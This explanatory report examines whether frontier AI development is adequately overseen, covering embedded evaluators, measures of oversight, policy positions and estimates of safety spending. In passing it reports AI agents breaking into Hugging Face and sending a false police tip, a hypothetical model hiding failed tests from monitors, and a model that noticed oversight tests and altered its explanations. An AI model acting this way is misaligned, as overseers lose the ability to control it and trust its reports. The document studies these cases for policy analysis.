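# Evidence on Whether AI Development Is Adequately Overseen

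## What adequate oversight means and how it can be measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and also do much of the testing that shows whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. People disagree about whether anyone outside the companies watches this work closely enough. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what oversight means, how much would be enough, and which measurements would settle the question.

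### Who watches the developers

Inside a company, safety staff test models and write up the risks, and executives and the board decide what to do about them. These people see more than anyone else, but they work for a business that competes on speed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early to meet a launch date.

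Outside evaluators are mostly small research organisations that companies invite in. METR, a nonprofit, has six employees working at Anthropic with company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal models, data and staff are usually called embedded evaluators. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November 2026 (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found their terms much more restrictive.

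Governments are the remaining overseers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. The EU AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. US federal legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but that may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

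### The four parts of oversight

Oversight means the arrangements that let someone other than an AI system's developers learn what the developers are doing, judge it, and make them change or stop it. Read strictly, this definition excludes a company's own safety team, because the company is the developer. The board is a borderline case, because directors can halt a release but are also responsible for the company. The safety team and the board still matter, because outsiders get much of their information through the company.

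The definition has four components, each of which can be checked separately: information, competence to judge it, independence from the developer, and power to act. The list in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is similar. An evaluator needs expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, freedom to publish. This list differs substantially from the definition because it has freedom to publish in place of power to act.

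Information is the easiest component to check, because access agreements spell out what an evaluator may see and when. The timing of access matters as much as its depth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model shortly before release misses a lot, because a model can do damage while the company is still using it internally, and because the risk depends partly on the monitoring and procedures around the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught this, since the problem arose much earlier in development.

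Competence is harder to judge from outside. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site over three visits, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. Mother Jones reported that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later conceded that they lacked good methods for understanding many agents working together. More talented investigators would have lacked those methods too.

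An evaluator's independence can be judged by who pays it and who chooses it. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations and public funds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Even METR is independent only in its funding, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

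Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much trust an outside auditor's findings deserve. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. The scale does not cover what anyone may do about the findings.

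Embedded evaluators have less power than bank examiners, as Julie Andersen Hill, a law school dean and expert on bank regulation, pointed out in remarks that appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Government examiners inside a large bank can order it to drop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers and, in the extreme, close it, while embedded evaluators can only investigate and report. Publishing findings can put some pressure on a company, but only if customers, journalists or legislators react. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can object in public to redactions. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, cautions in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has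 since asked US lawmakers for rules that would allow a model's training or deployment to be blocked in specified conditions, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

An oversight body can have three of the four components and still fail. Suppose a country sets up an AI inspectorate with sixty capable engineers, funds it from general taxation, and gives it the legal right to monitor every large training run live, but no power to halt one. In March an inspector notices that a model in training at a company called Tarn has started hiding failed tests from its monitors. Her analysis is correct and reaches Tarn's chief executive within a week. Tarn's managers disagree with it in good faith and a competitor is due to launch in April, so they finish the training and release the model. Now suppose instead that the inspectorate can halt any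 run, but Tarn decides which logs it sees. The inspector never sees the evidence that would give her a reason to halt the run.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

People who study regulation sort their measures by stage of the process. Input measures cover resources, such as budgets and staff. Output measures cover the work done, such as tests, reports and inspections. Outcome measures cover the results, which include harm, near misses and failures caught in time. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014), on a framework from the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), explains that inputs are worth measuring because a policy can be officially in place with few resources behind it.

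Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. This is an example of an input in AI oversight. Most of the money has not yet been spent, and even money that a company has spent may have gone to the wrong tests.

A published safety assessment is an output, and counting such assessments is a poor way to judge their contents. The Hugging Face investigation counts as one report, and it would still count as one if the team had spent six months on site instead of six days. Counts can also understate how much testing developers do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) checked which safety and responsibility benchmarks (standard public tests) the developers of seven well-known models had reported. Most entries were empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results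 on more than two benchmarks. Stanford HAI notes that the companies do test internally but seldom disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. The empty entries therefore show poor disclosure but are weak evidence about how much testing the companies did.

Outcomes are closest to what people care about, and the most common way to measure them is to count incidents. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects cases from news in many languages, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. That month's count exceeds the AI Incident Database's total for 2025 because the methods differ. According to Stanford HAI, the human-edited database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. Many entries, such as cloned shop websites and romance scams that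 use deepfake videos of an actor, also have little to do with how companies develop frontier models. A rising count may reflect worse oversight, wider use of AI or more attentive journalists.

A low count is also hard to interpret when the harm is rare. Suppose that poor oversight leaves a 5 per cent chance of a disaster each year. The chance of ten years in a row without one is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰), so a decade without disaster would be more likely than not even if oversight was poor throughout. Near misses help because they are more common, but the number recorded depends on who was looking and whether the company told anyone.

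### Adequate by which standard

Oversight, or investment in safety, is adequate if it meets a stated standard. The term is uninformative unless the standard is specified, and arguments about AI commonly use four.

AI oversight can be measured against practice in other hazardous industries. Amodei made this comparison in June 2026, arguing that frontier models, like aeroplanes, should go through mandatory testing and that government should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail, as Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. Brundage and colleagues likewise find that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The comparison depends heavily on the industry chosen, since company accounts and aircraft are subject to very different regimes. Matching another industry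 also doesn't guarantee safety. Hill, who stressed how much power bank examiners have, also said that they failed to prevent major bank collapses and that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks.

A cost-benefit calculation compares the harm that extra oversight prevents, on average, with its expense, delay and lost benefits. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents with the wrong goals might seize much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $300 billion, stricter oversight would be worth up to $3 billion if it lowered the chance of that loss by one percentage point, but only up to $30 million if it lowered the chance by a hundredth of a percentage point. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, told CNBC that it had not seen the combination of hidden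 conduct and unprecedented ability that people fear. Someone who shares his impression will probably use the smaller reduction, and can consistently reject an inspectorate that the larger one would justify.

A third standard is whether a company keeps its own promises, but the company can rewrite them. In 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a document that says which dangerous capabilities a company tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it will then do. Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy then in force set general capability thresholds for the fourth level but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests originally promised. Anthropic's spokesperson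 called the 2023 text outdated. On Obsolete's account, the release fell short of the first version, while Anthropic judged it by the later one. Anyone who uses this standard therefore has to say which version they mean.

The remaining standard is the law, which requires only what legislators have chosen to require. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the state bills Anthropic had backed in California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, which Amodei now considers insufficient. A company can comply with a disclosure law even if no outsider has the power to stop what it is doing.

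Whether OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside evaluators provide adequate oversight depends on the standard used. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Under the agreements, Apollo's staff work within OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information on grounds such as security or intellectual property and chooses which employees they may speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that these terms plausibly satisfy the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment by companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but do not satisfy Altman's pledge. He also observes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to make the agreements, so they cannot fail a legal test. They fail the standard of bank supervision because the evaluators have no power to halt anything. Judging them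 by a cost-benefit calculation would require estimates of the probabilities involved.

### Governance gaps and perception gaps

A governance gap exists when there is less oversight than a stated standard requires. A perception gap exists when the public believes there is more or less oversight than there is. Finding a governance gap takes evidence about institutions, and finding a perception gap also takes a survey. Governments have long treated perception as worth measuring separately. *OECD Releases Report on Measuring Regulatory Performance* (Gaffney, 2012) describes an OECD guide to perception surveys for officials who want to evaluate their regulatory systems.

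With one standard fixed, there are four combinations.

| | The public believes there is no governance gap | The public believes there is a governance gap |
|---|---|---|
| **No governance gap** | Trust with good reason | Perception gap: the public is too worried |
| **Governance gap** | Both gaps: the public is too trusting | Worry with good reason |

Excessive trust in AI oversight is just as possible as excessive worry, though people who call public concern about AI a problem of perception usually mean the worry. When trust is excessive, both gaps exist together. Hill said of embedded evaluators that AI companies seem to want someone to look inside and then tell the public that everything is fine. If an evaluator with narrow access and no power reassures people, their trust rises even though oversight has hardly changed.

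The table is also a simplification, because people can reach the right verdict from wrong facts. Someone who thinks that no government body tests frontier models before release is mistaken, because UK AISI and CAISI do. That person may still be right that oversight falls short of what aviation requires. In that case there is both a governance gap and a perception gap, and the worry is justified. General discontent is even harder to place in the table. Stanton's report on the November 2026 US midterms includes the view that voters were "unhappy about AI", but a voter can be unhappy about lost jobs or cyberattacks without having any belief about who inspects the companies.

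## The main views on whether oversight is adequate

Those who think AI oversight falls far short include, unusually, the heads of companies that stricter oversight would constrain. The Trump administration, some venture investors and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagree, and trust existing law and the companies' self-interest. Some researchers think the evidence is too weak to support either view. Other critics take the danger seriously but distrust the companies asking for rules.

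### The case that oversight falls far short

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Automated AI development, also called recursive self-improvement, means AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. The signers asked for the means to slow development rather than for an immediate slowdown, which suggests they thought nobody yet had those means.

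In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend, and monitoring means being able to tell whether it does. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that early results in 2023 persuaded him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He expects and hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily more often until they share safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, paraphrases him as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling when it must but cannot manage the problem alone, and that enforcing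 formal safety bars will take wider measures, including international coordination.

Competition is the main reason one company's restraint may not be enough. A company that delays a model puts itself at a disadvantage, while how much safety the delay adds depends on what other companies do. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), in the same autumn that OpenAI and Anthropic held models back. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent because Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died.

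Amodei's case rests on two developments. First, he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers believe that AI's own help explains much of the speedup. The second development is the Hugging Face break-in, which did little damage but prompted Amodei to warn about more capable swarms.

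Amodei now favours slowing down, though he did not always. When others proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Models now show the behaviour that researchers need to understand. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent that time on alignment.

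His ideas about legislation have hardened too. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. His call that month for a government power to block dangerous models already went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in more detail:

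- Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
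- A much more capable model could not help to build later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds.

Amodei wants the law to establish a power to block, which embedded evaluators lack, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he writes in a passage that appears in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He would also keep the existing right to sue for harm, let states go further than the federal law, and apply the law only to frontier companies.

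Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It gives human control as both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit it. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it became too much smarter than people, so they want a cap on the difference that could be raised as confidence in safety grows. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), a developer would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower number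 means better prediction. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

OpenAI also complains that it must make major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies follow comparable standards. But Altman has stressed legislation less than Amodei has. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* reports that in September he welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for it before addressing safety.

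David Robinson led OpenAI's work on safety transparency and resigned this autumn after more than three years at the company. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, which Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises, he criticises the company's culture, arguing that OpenAI fixes problems only once they appear and that this approach practically guarantees failures. Nuclear engineers and aircraft designers learned from disasters to build in redundancy, so that no single broken part or human mistake can kill people. Robinson thinks AI companies work with "far less redundancy and rigor", although an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than any single meltdown. He told the Associated Press that the White House Accord is "no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.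 He added that new model generations now arrive weeks apart and that he expects very serious safety challenges soon.

The same report includes objections from two former government officials. Sarah Myers West, who advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on AI and now co-directs the nonprofit AI Now, said self-regulation has consistently "failed to work". She considers the Accord even weaker than the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden, which had specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. Graham Steele, formerly of the US Treasury, asked whether companies should make decisions with such broad social and political consequences at all. His objection concerns who has the right to decide, so better testing would not answer it.

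Some safety researchers think even Amodei's proposals fall far short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so a domestic slowdown is unlikely to be enough. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Their executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, goes further. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that he does not believe anyone can scale AI safely, and that he said people who work on scaling "are doing something wrong".

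Mowshowitz worries that a law requiring tests may change little unless a bad result has consequences, because the major companies already test their models. Risk reports are also easy to game if a company ignores their spirit, and it is unclear who would decide whether a report is good enough.

### The case that existing law and self-interest are enough

After the companies signed the Accord, Trump told reporters he was "seeing tremendous self-policing". His administration has moved federal policy away from oversight and towards growth. It repealed Biden's executive order on AI, dropped a requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, and in December 2025 issued an order aimed at blocking state regulation, arguing that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry. Trump calls AI "the Golden Goose", warns voters not to kill it, and thinks unrestrained development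 is the way to beat China.

People who hold this view still expect the companies to be held accountable. When Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website, the White House said that notifying the government and fixing the problem were "not optional", the Los Angeles Times reports. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers, and it did not need a new AI statute to do so.

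Liability is the main legal mechanism that supporters have in mind. If an AI agent damages a company's systems, the company can sue the developer, and a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care. A developer that expects to pay for such damage has a reason to prevent it. Officials don't have to work out in advance which precautions are right, which is attractive when the technology changes every few months. Huang made this argument in an interview after Amodei's September essay, pointing to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents. He called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware, and said that if the experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". On this reasoning, a lab is either safe enough to continue or should close, and an industry-wide slowdown is the wrong response in both cases.

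Companies have their own reasons to be careful, and they have recently acted on them at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models and put off its next training run by at least six weeks. Neither was under a legal order to do so. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors showed no clear sign of objecting. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though a single day's price can move for many reasons.

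Amodei describes how competition can improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few of these conversations, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and calls it very strong. Amodei also wants regulation, but someone who believes in this mechanism can reasonably ask how much a regulator would add.

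Opponents of new rules also think a regulator would do harm. David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised Trump on AI, says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", according to Kahn (2026) in *Fortune*. The DMV (Department of Motor Vehicles) issues driving licences in many US states and is known for slow bureaucracy. At an investment event in San Francisco in October, founders and investors said the government's hands-off approach would raise profits for companies that build AI defence and security systems. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the data company Palantir, told Mills that people can work out how to scale AI safely, and that open models, which anyone can download and inspect, are one way to do it.

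A second harm is that rules could entrench the companies that already lead. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where regulation comes to serve the industry it was meant to control. Fixed costs are one way this happens. If compliance costs $5 million a year in lawyers, testers and paperwork, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 10%. Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies, and some existing bills exempt those below a revenue threshold. But Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that such exemptions free them from heavier compliance burdens. A start-up that hopes to reach the frontier also has to plan for crossing the threshold.

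Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, raised a related objection to Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI, but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also argues that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut others out.

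### The case that the evidence is too thin

A third group accepts neither view, because much of what is known about frontier AI comes from the companies and quickly goes out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may impose rules that do not work if they act before the risks are well understood, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

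OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its test results can be cited both for and against the view that oversight works. In one internal test of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with the previous model to 3.4 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor. When OpenAI tested the model's ability to evade oversight, it began to recognise that it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly. The lower figure may mean that Astra behaves better, or partly that it is better at noticing tests.

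In 2025, researchers disagreed over what policymakers should do under this kind of uncertainty. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argued that policy should rest on credible evidence and help produce it faster. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. The resulting evidence would make some disputes about AI easier to settle.

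In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn against demanding too much evidence before regulating AI. They agree that evidence is irreplaceable, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Waiting may also fail to produce the evidence, because AI companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish what would count against them. They argue that regulation should first aim to help people find and study the risks.

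Both groups would start with disclosure and research. They differ mainly on the burden of proof in the meantime. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about rules based on weak evidence, while Casper and colleagues worry more about weak evidence being used as a reason to have no rules.

Amodei used to favour a gradual approach as well. He argued for starting with transparency laws, which would produce the evidence for stricter rules later, and warned that overly prescriptive legislation could end up as "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* called this "dangerously naive" because Amodei himself expected powerful AI within one or two years and governments move slowly. Whether it makes sense to gather evidence first depends heavily on how much time there is, since five years of data collection would be too slow if a crisis came in two.

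### Critics who accept the danger but distrust the companies

Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, believes that many people in the industry are sincere about safety, but he also sees a conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums on models, and cheaper competitors are catching up. Many of these competitors are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, modify and run, and many come from China. Mozilla reported in September that the leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight ones. "They don't have huge moats," von Thun told Tom's Hardware, meaning that the leading companies have little protection from rivals. He warns against letting them form a "safety cartel", because if they help decide what counts as safe, they may choose a definition that their competitors cannot meet.

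Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for a slowdown "very suspicious". She thinks the companies have both real safety concerns and commercial anxiety. Other critics suspect that Amodei and Altman published their September statements with their companies' stock market listings and the midterm elections in mind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei writes that Anthropic has long been accused of hype and regulatory capture for supporting regulation.

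A warning can be true even if the company giving it has a commercial motive, and the sensible response is to have someone else check it. Von Thun similarly thinks that AI safety is a real concern but that companies should not be the ones to handle it. He points to the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents. He would add competition rules and interoperability requirements so that customers can switch between suppliers. Le Pogam shares his fear that the leading companies will write the rules, but opposes Amodei's law for that reason, whereas von Thun wants public bodies to write the rules instead.

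Mills reports that some people also distrust the independent safety groups that evaluate AI, because some of these groups have close ties to the industry and because investors and funders overlap across the AI research community.

### The questions in dispute

Many of these disagreements depend on facts that someone could check. One is how much AI companies invest in safety, because if self-interest makes them careful, it should show in their budgets. Robinson's comparison with nuclear power and aviation raises the harder question of how much investment would be enough.

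In his remark about shutting labs down, Huang assumes that someone can discover an unsafe lab and has the authority to close it, so it matters what government bodies can see and stop. Where they can do little, the public depends on the companies' own safety frameworks. People disagree about what the companies commit to in them, how to grade them, whether the companies keep those commitments, and who can check.

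The two sides also disagree about what incidents show. Amodei treats the Hugging Face break-in as a warning of something much worse, while people who trust liability can treat it as the kind of harm that courts already handle. Both sides also claim to speak for the public, so it matters what people believe and know about AI oversight. This also bears on the last dispute, over whether public worry reflects a governance gap, a perception gap or both.

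## What AI companies invest in safety

Companies seldom publish how much money, computing power or staff time they devote to making AI systems safe. Outsiders estimate these amounts from company accounts, figures that executives mention in interviews, job titles, and the share of a company's published research that deals with safety. These measures are inaccurate in different ways, but all of them depend on how the person counting defines safety.

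### What counts as safety

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". Almost anything that makes a product less harmful fits this definition, including a better spam filter. Someone mainly worried about losing control of AI might count only research on that problem and tests for it. At least three expensive activities would fit OpenAI's definition but not this narrower one: security, product moderation, and training models to follow instructions.

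A newly trained language model is good at continuing text but bad at doing what people ask. Companies correct this partly by asking people to rate the model's answers and then rewarding the model for answers like the ones they preferred. This training teaches the model to refuse requests for help building a bomb, and also makes it worth paying for. There is a good argument for counting the training as safety spending, because making a model behave as people intend is alignment work. The argument against counting it is that a company with no interest in safety would still do most of it.

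Security spending is just as hard to classify. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing outside software with its own. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a safety measure because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. But Anthropic also wants secure clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets, and any company with valuable secrets would pay to protect them.

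Product moderation includes closing fraudsters' accounts and filtering abusive images. It protects people from harm but does little to stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test environment.

One way to define safety investment is to count only what a company would not do for profit alone. This definition excludes most moderation and much of the training, but it is hard to apply because customers, recruits and the risk of lawsuits all give companies commercial reasons to be careful.

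The choice can change the result by a factor of ten. Suppose a company called Corvane spends $10 billion a year and publishes accurate accounts.

| What Corvane pays for | Cost | Running total, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment and on how models work inside | $120 million | 1.2% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $80 million | 2% |
| Monitoring of agents and training runs | $300 million | 5% |
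| Security | $500 million | 10% |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $700 million | 17% |
| Product moderation | $300 million | 20% |
| Everything else | $8 billion | 100% |

Corvane's accounts can correctly be read as showing that it spends either 2 or 20 per cent of its budget on safety, depending on which rows are counted. A critic who counts only the first two rows says 2 per cent, while Corvane's chief executive adds the next four and says 20 per cent.

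They could also divide by different totals. If $4 billion of the budget goes on research and development, the critic's $200 million is 5 per cent of that. If Corvane counts the first three rows this year and adds its security department next year, its reported safety share doubles from 5 to 10 per cent without any new work.

### Money

A company's accounts are the most reliable source on its finances, because it can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October, when it filed to sell shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a preliminary prospectus, and the company states on the cover that the information is incomplete and may change.

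Anthropic reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express (2026). That was 55 per cent of its $16.3 billion revenue. The newspaper's account of the prospectus includes no separate figure for safety spending, and US accounting rules do not require one. Companies usually group operating costs under headings such as research and development, sales, and administration, and safety work can fall under any of them.

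The $8.95 billion is therefore useful mainly for scale. If 1 per cent of it went to safety, Anthropic would have spent about $90 million on safety in six months, and if 10 per cent did, about $900 million. The total doesn't show which figure is closer. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in outside evaluation, which is only one part of a safety budget. That averages at least $200 million a year, and $200 million is about 1.1 per cent of its annual computing costs at the early 2026 rate.

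Using the wrong total could badly distort the share of spending that goes to safety. Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge on financial instruments that can convert into shares, not money the company spent. Its operating costs were about $17 billion (revenue plus an operating loss of $693 million). Adding the accounting charge to those costs would make safety's share look about five times smaller.

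Accounts also don't show the income a company gives up for safety, for example by delaying a model or blocking customers who break its rules. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. If the same share applied to the first half of the year, that was roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Blocking those customers sooner would have cost Anthropic much of that income, but the loss would not have appeared as safety spending.

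Foundations and governments pay for some safety research, which therefore does not appear in the companies' accounts. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research, and UK AISI launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. These figures cover single programmes, not yearly totals for the field. The $40 million is less than 0.5% of what Anthropic spent on computing in six months. Anthropic was also one of the UK fund's backers, so adding company and public funding together may count some money twice.

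### Computing power

Many experiments on large models need expensive chips, so a safety team with a large salary budget but few chips may achieve little. The computing power a company gives its safety team is therefore a good measure of how seriously it takes safety work, but outsiders can hardly estimate it.

They can do better with training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate what companies spent on the last training run of each released model. They start from the number of calculations the run needed and convert it into money:

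cost = calculations ÷ (peak speed of a chip per second × share of that speed in use × 3,600) × price of a chip for an hour

The cost estimates assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second per chip for most models. For the main phase of training, they assume that chips run at roughly 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each. A run of 10²⁴ calculations would then cost between about $1.2 million and $5.6 million. The method gives only a range, but it uses inputs that outsiders can observe or estimate.

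Denain and Wu compare the cost of final training runs with companies' total spending on computing for research and development. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the total from the companies' stock market listing documents. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of it at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 put the share at 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research.

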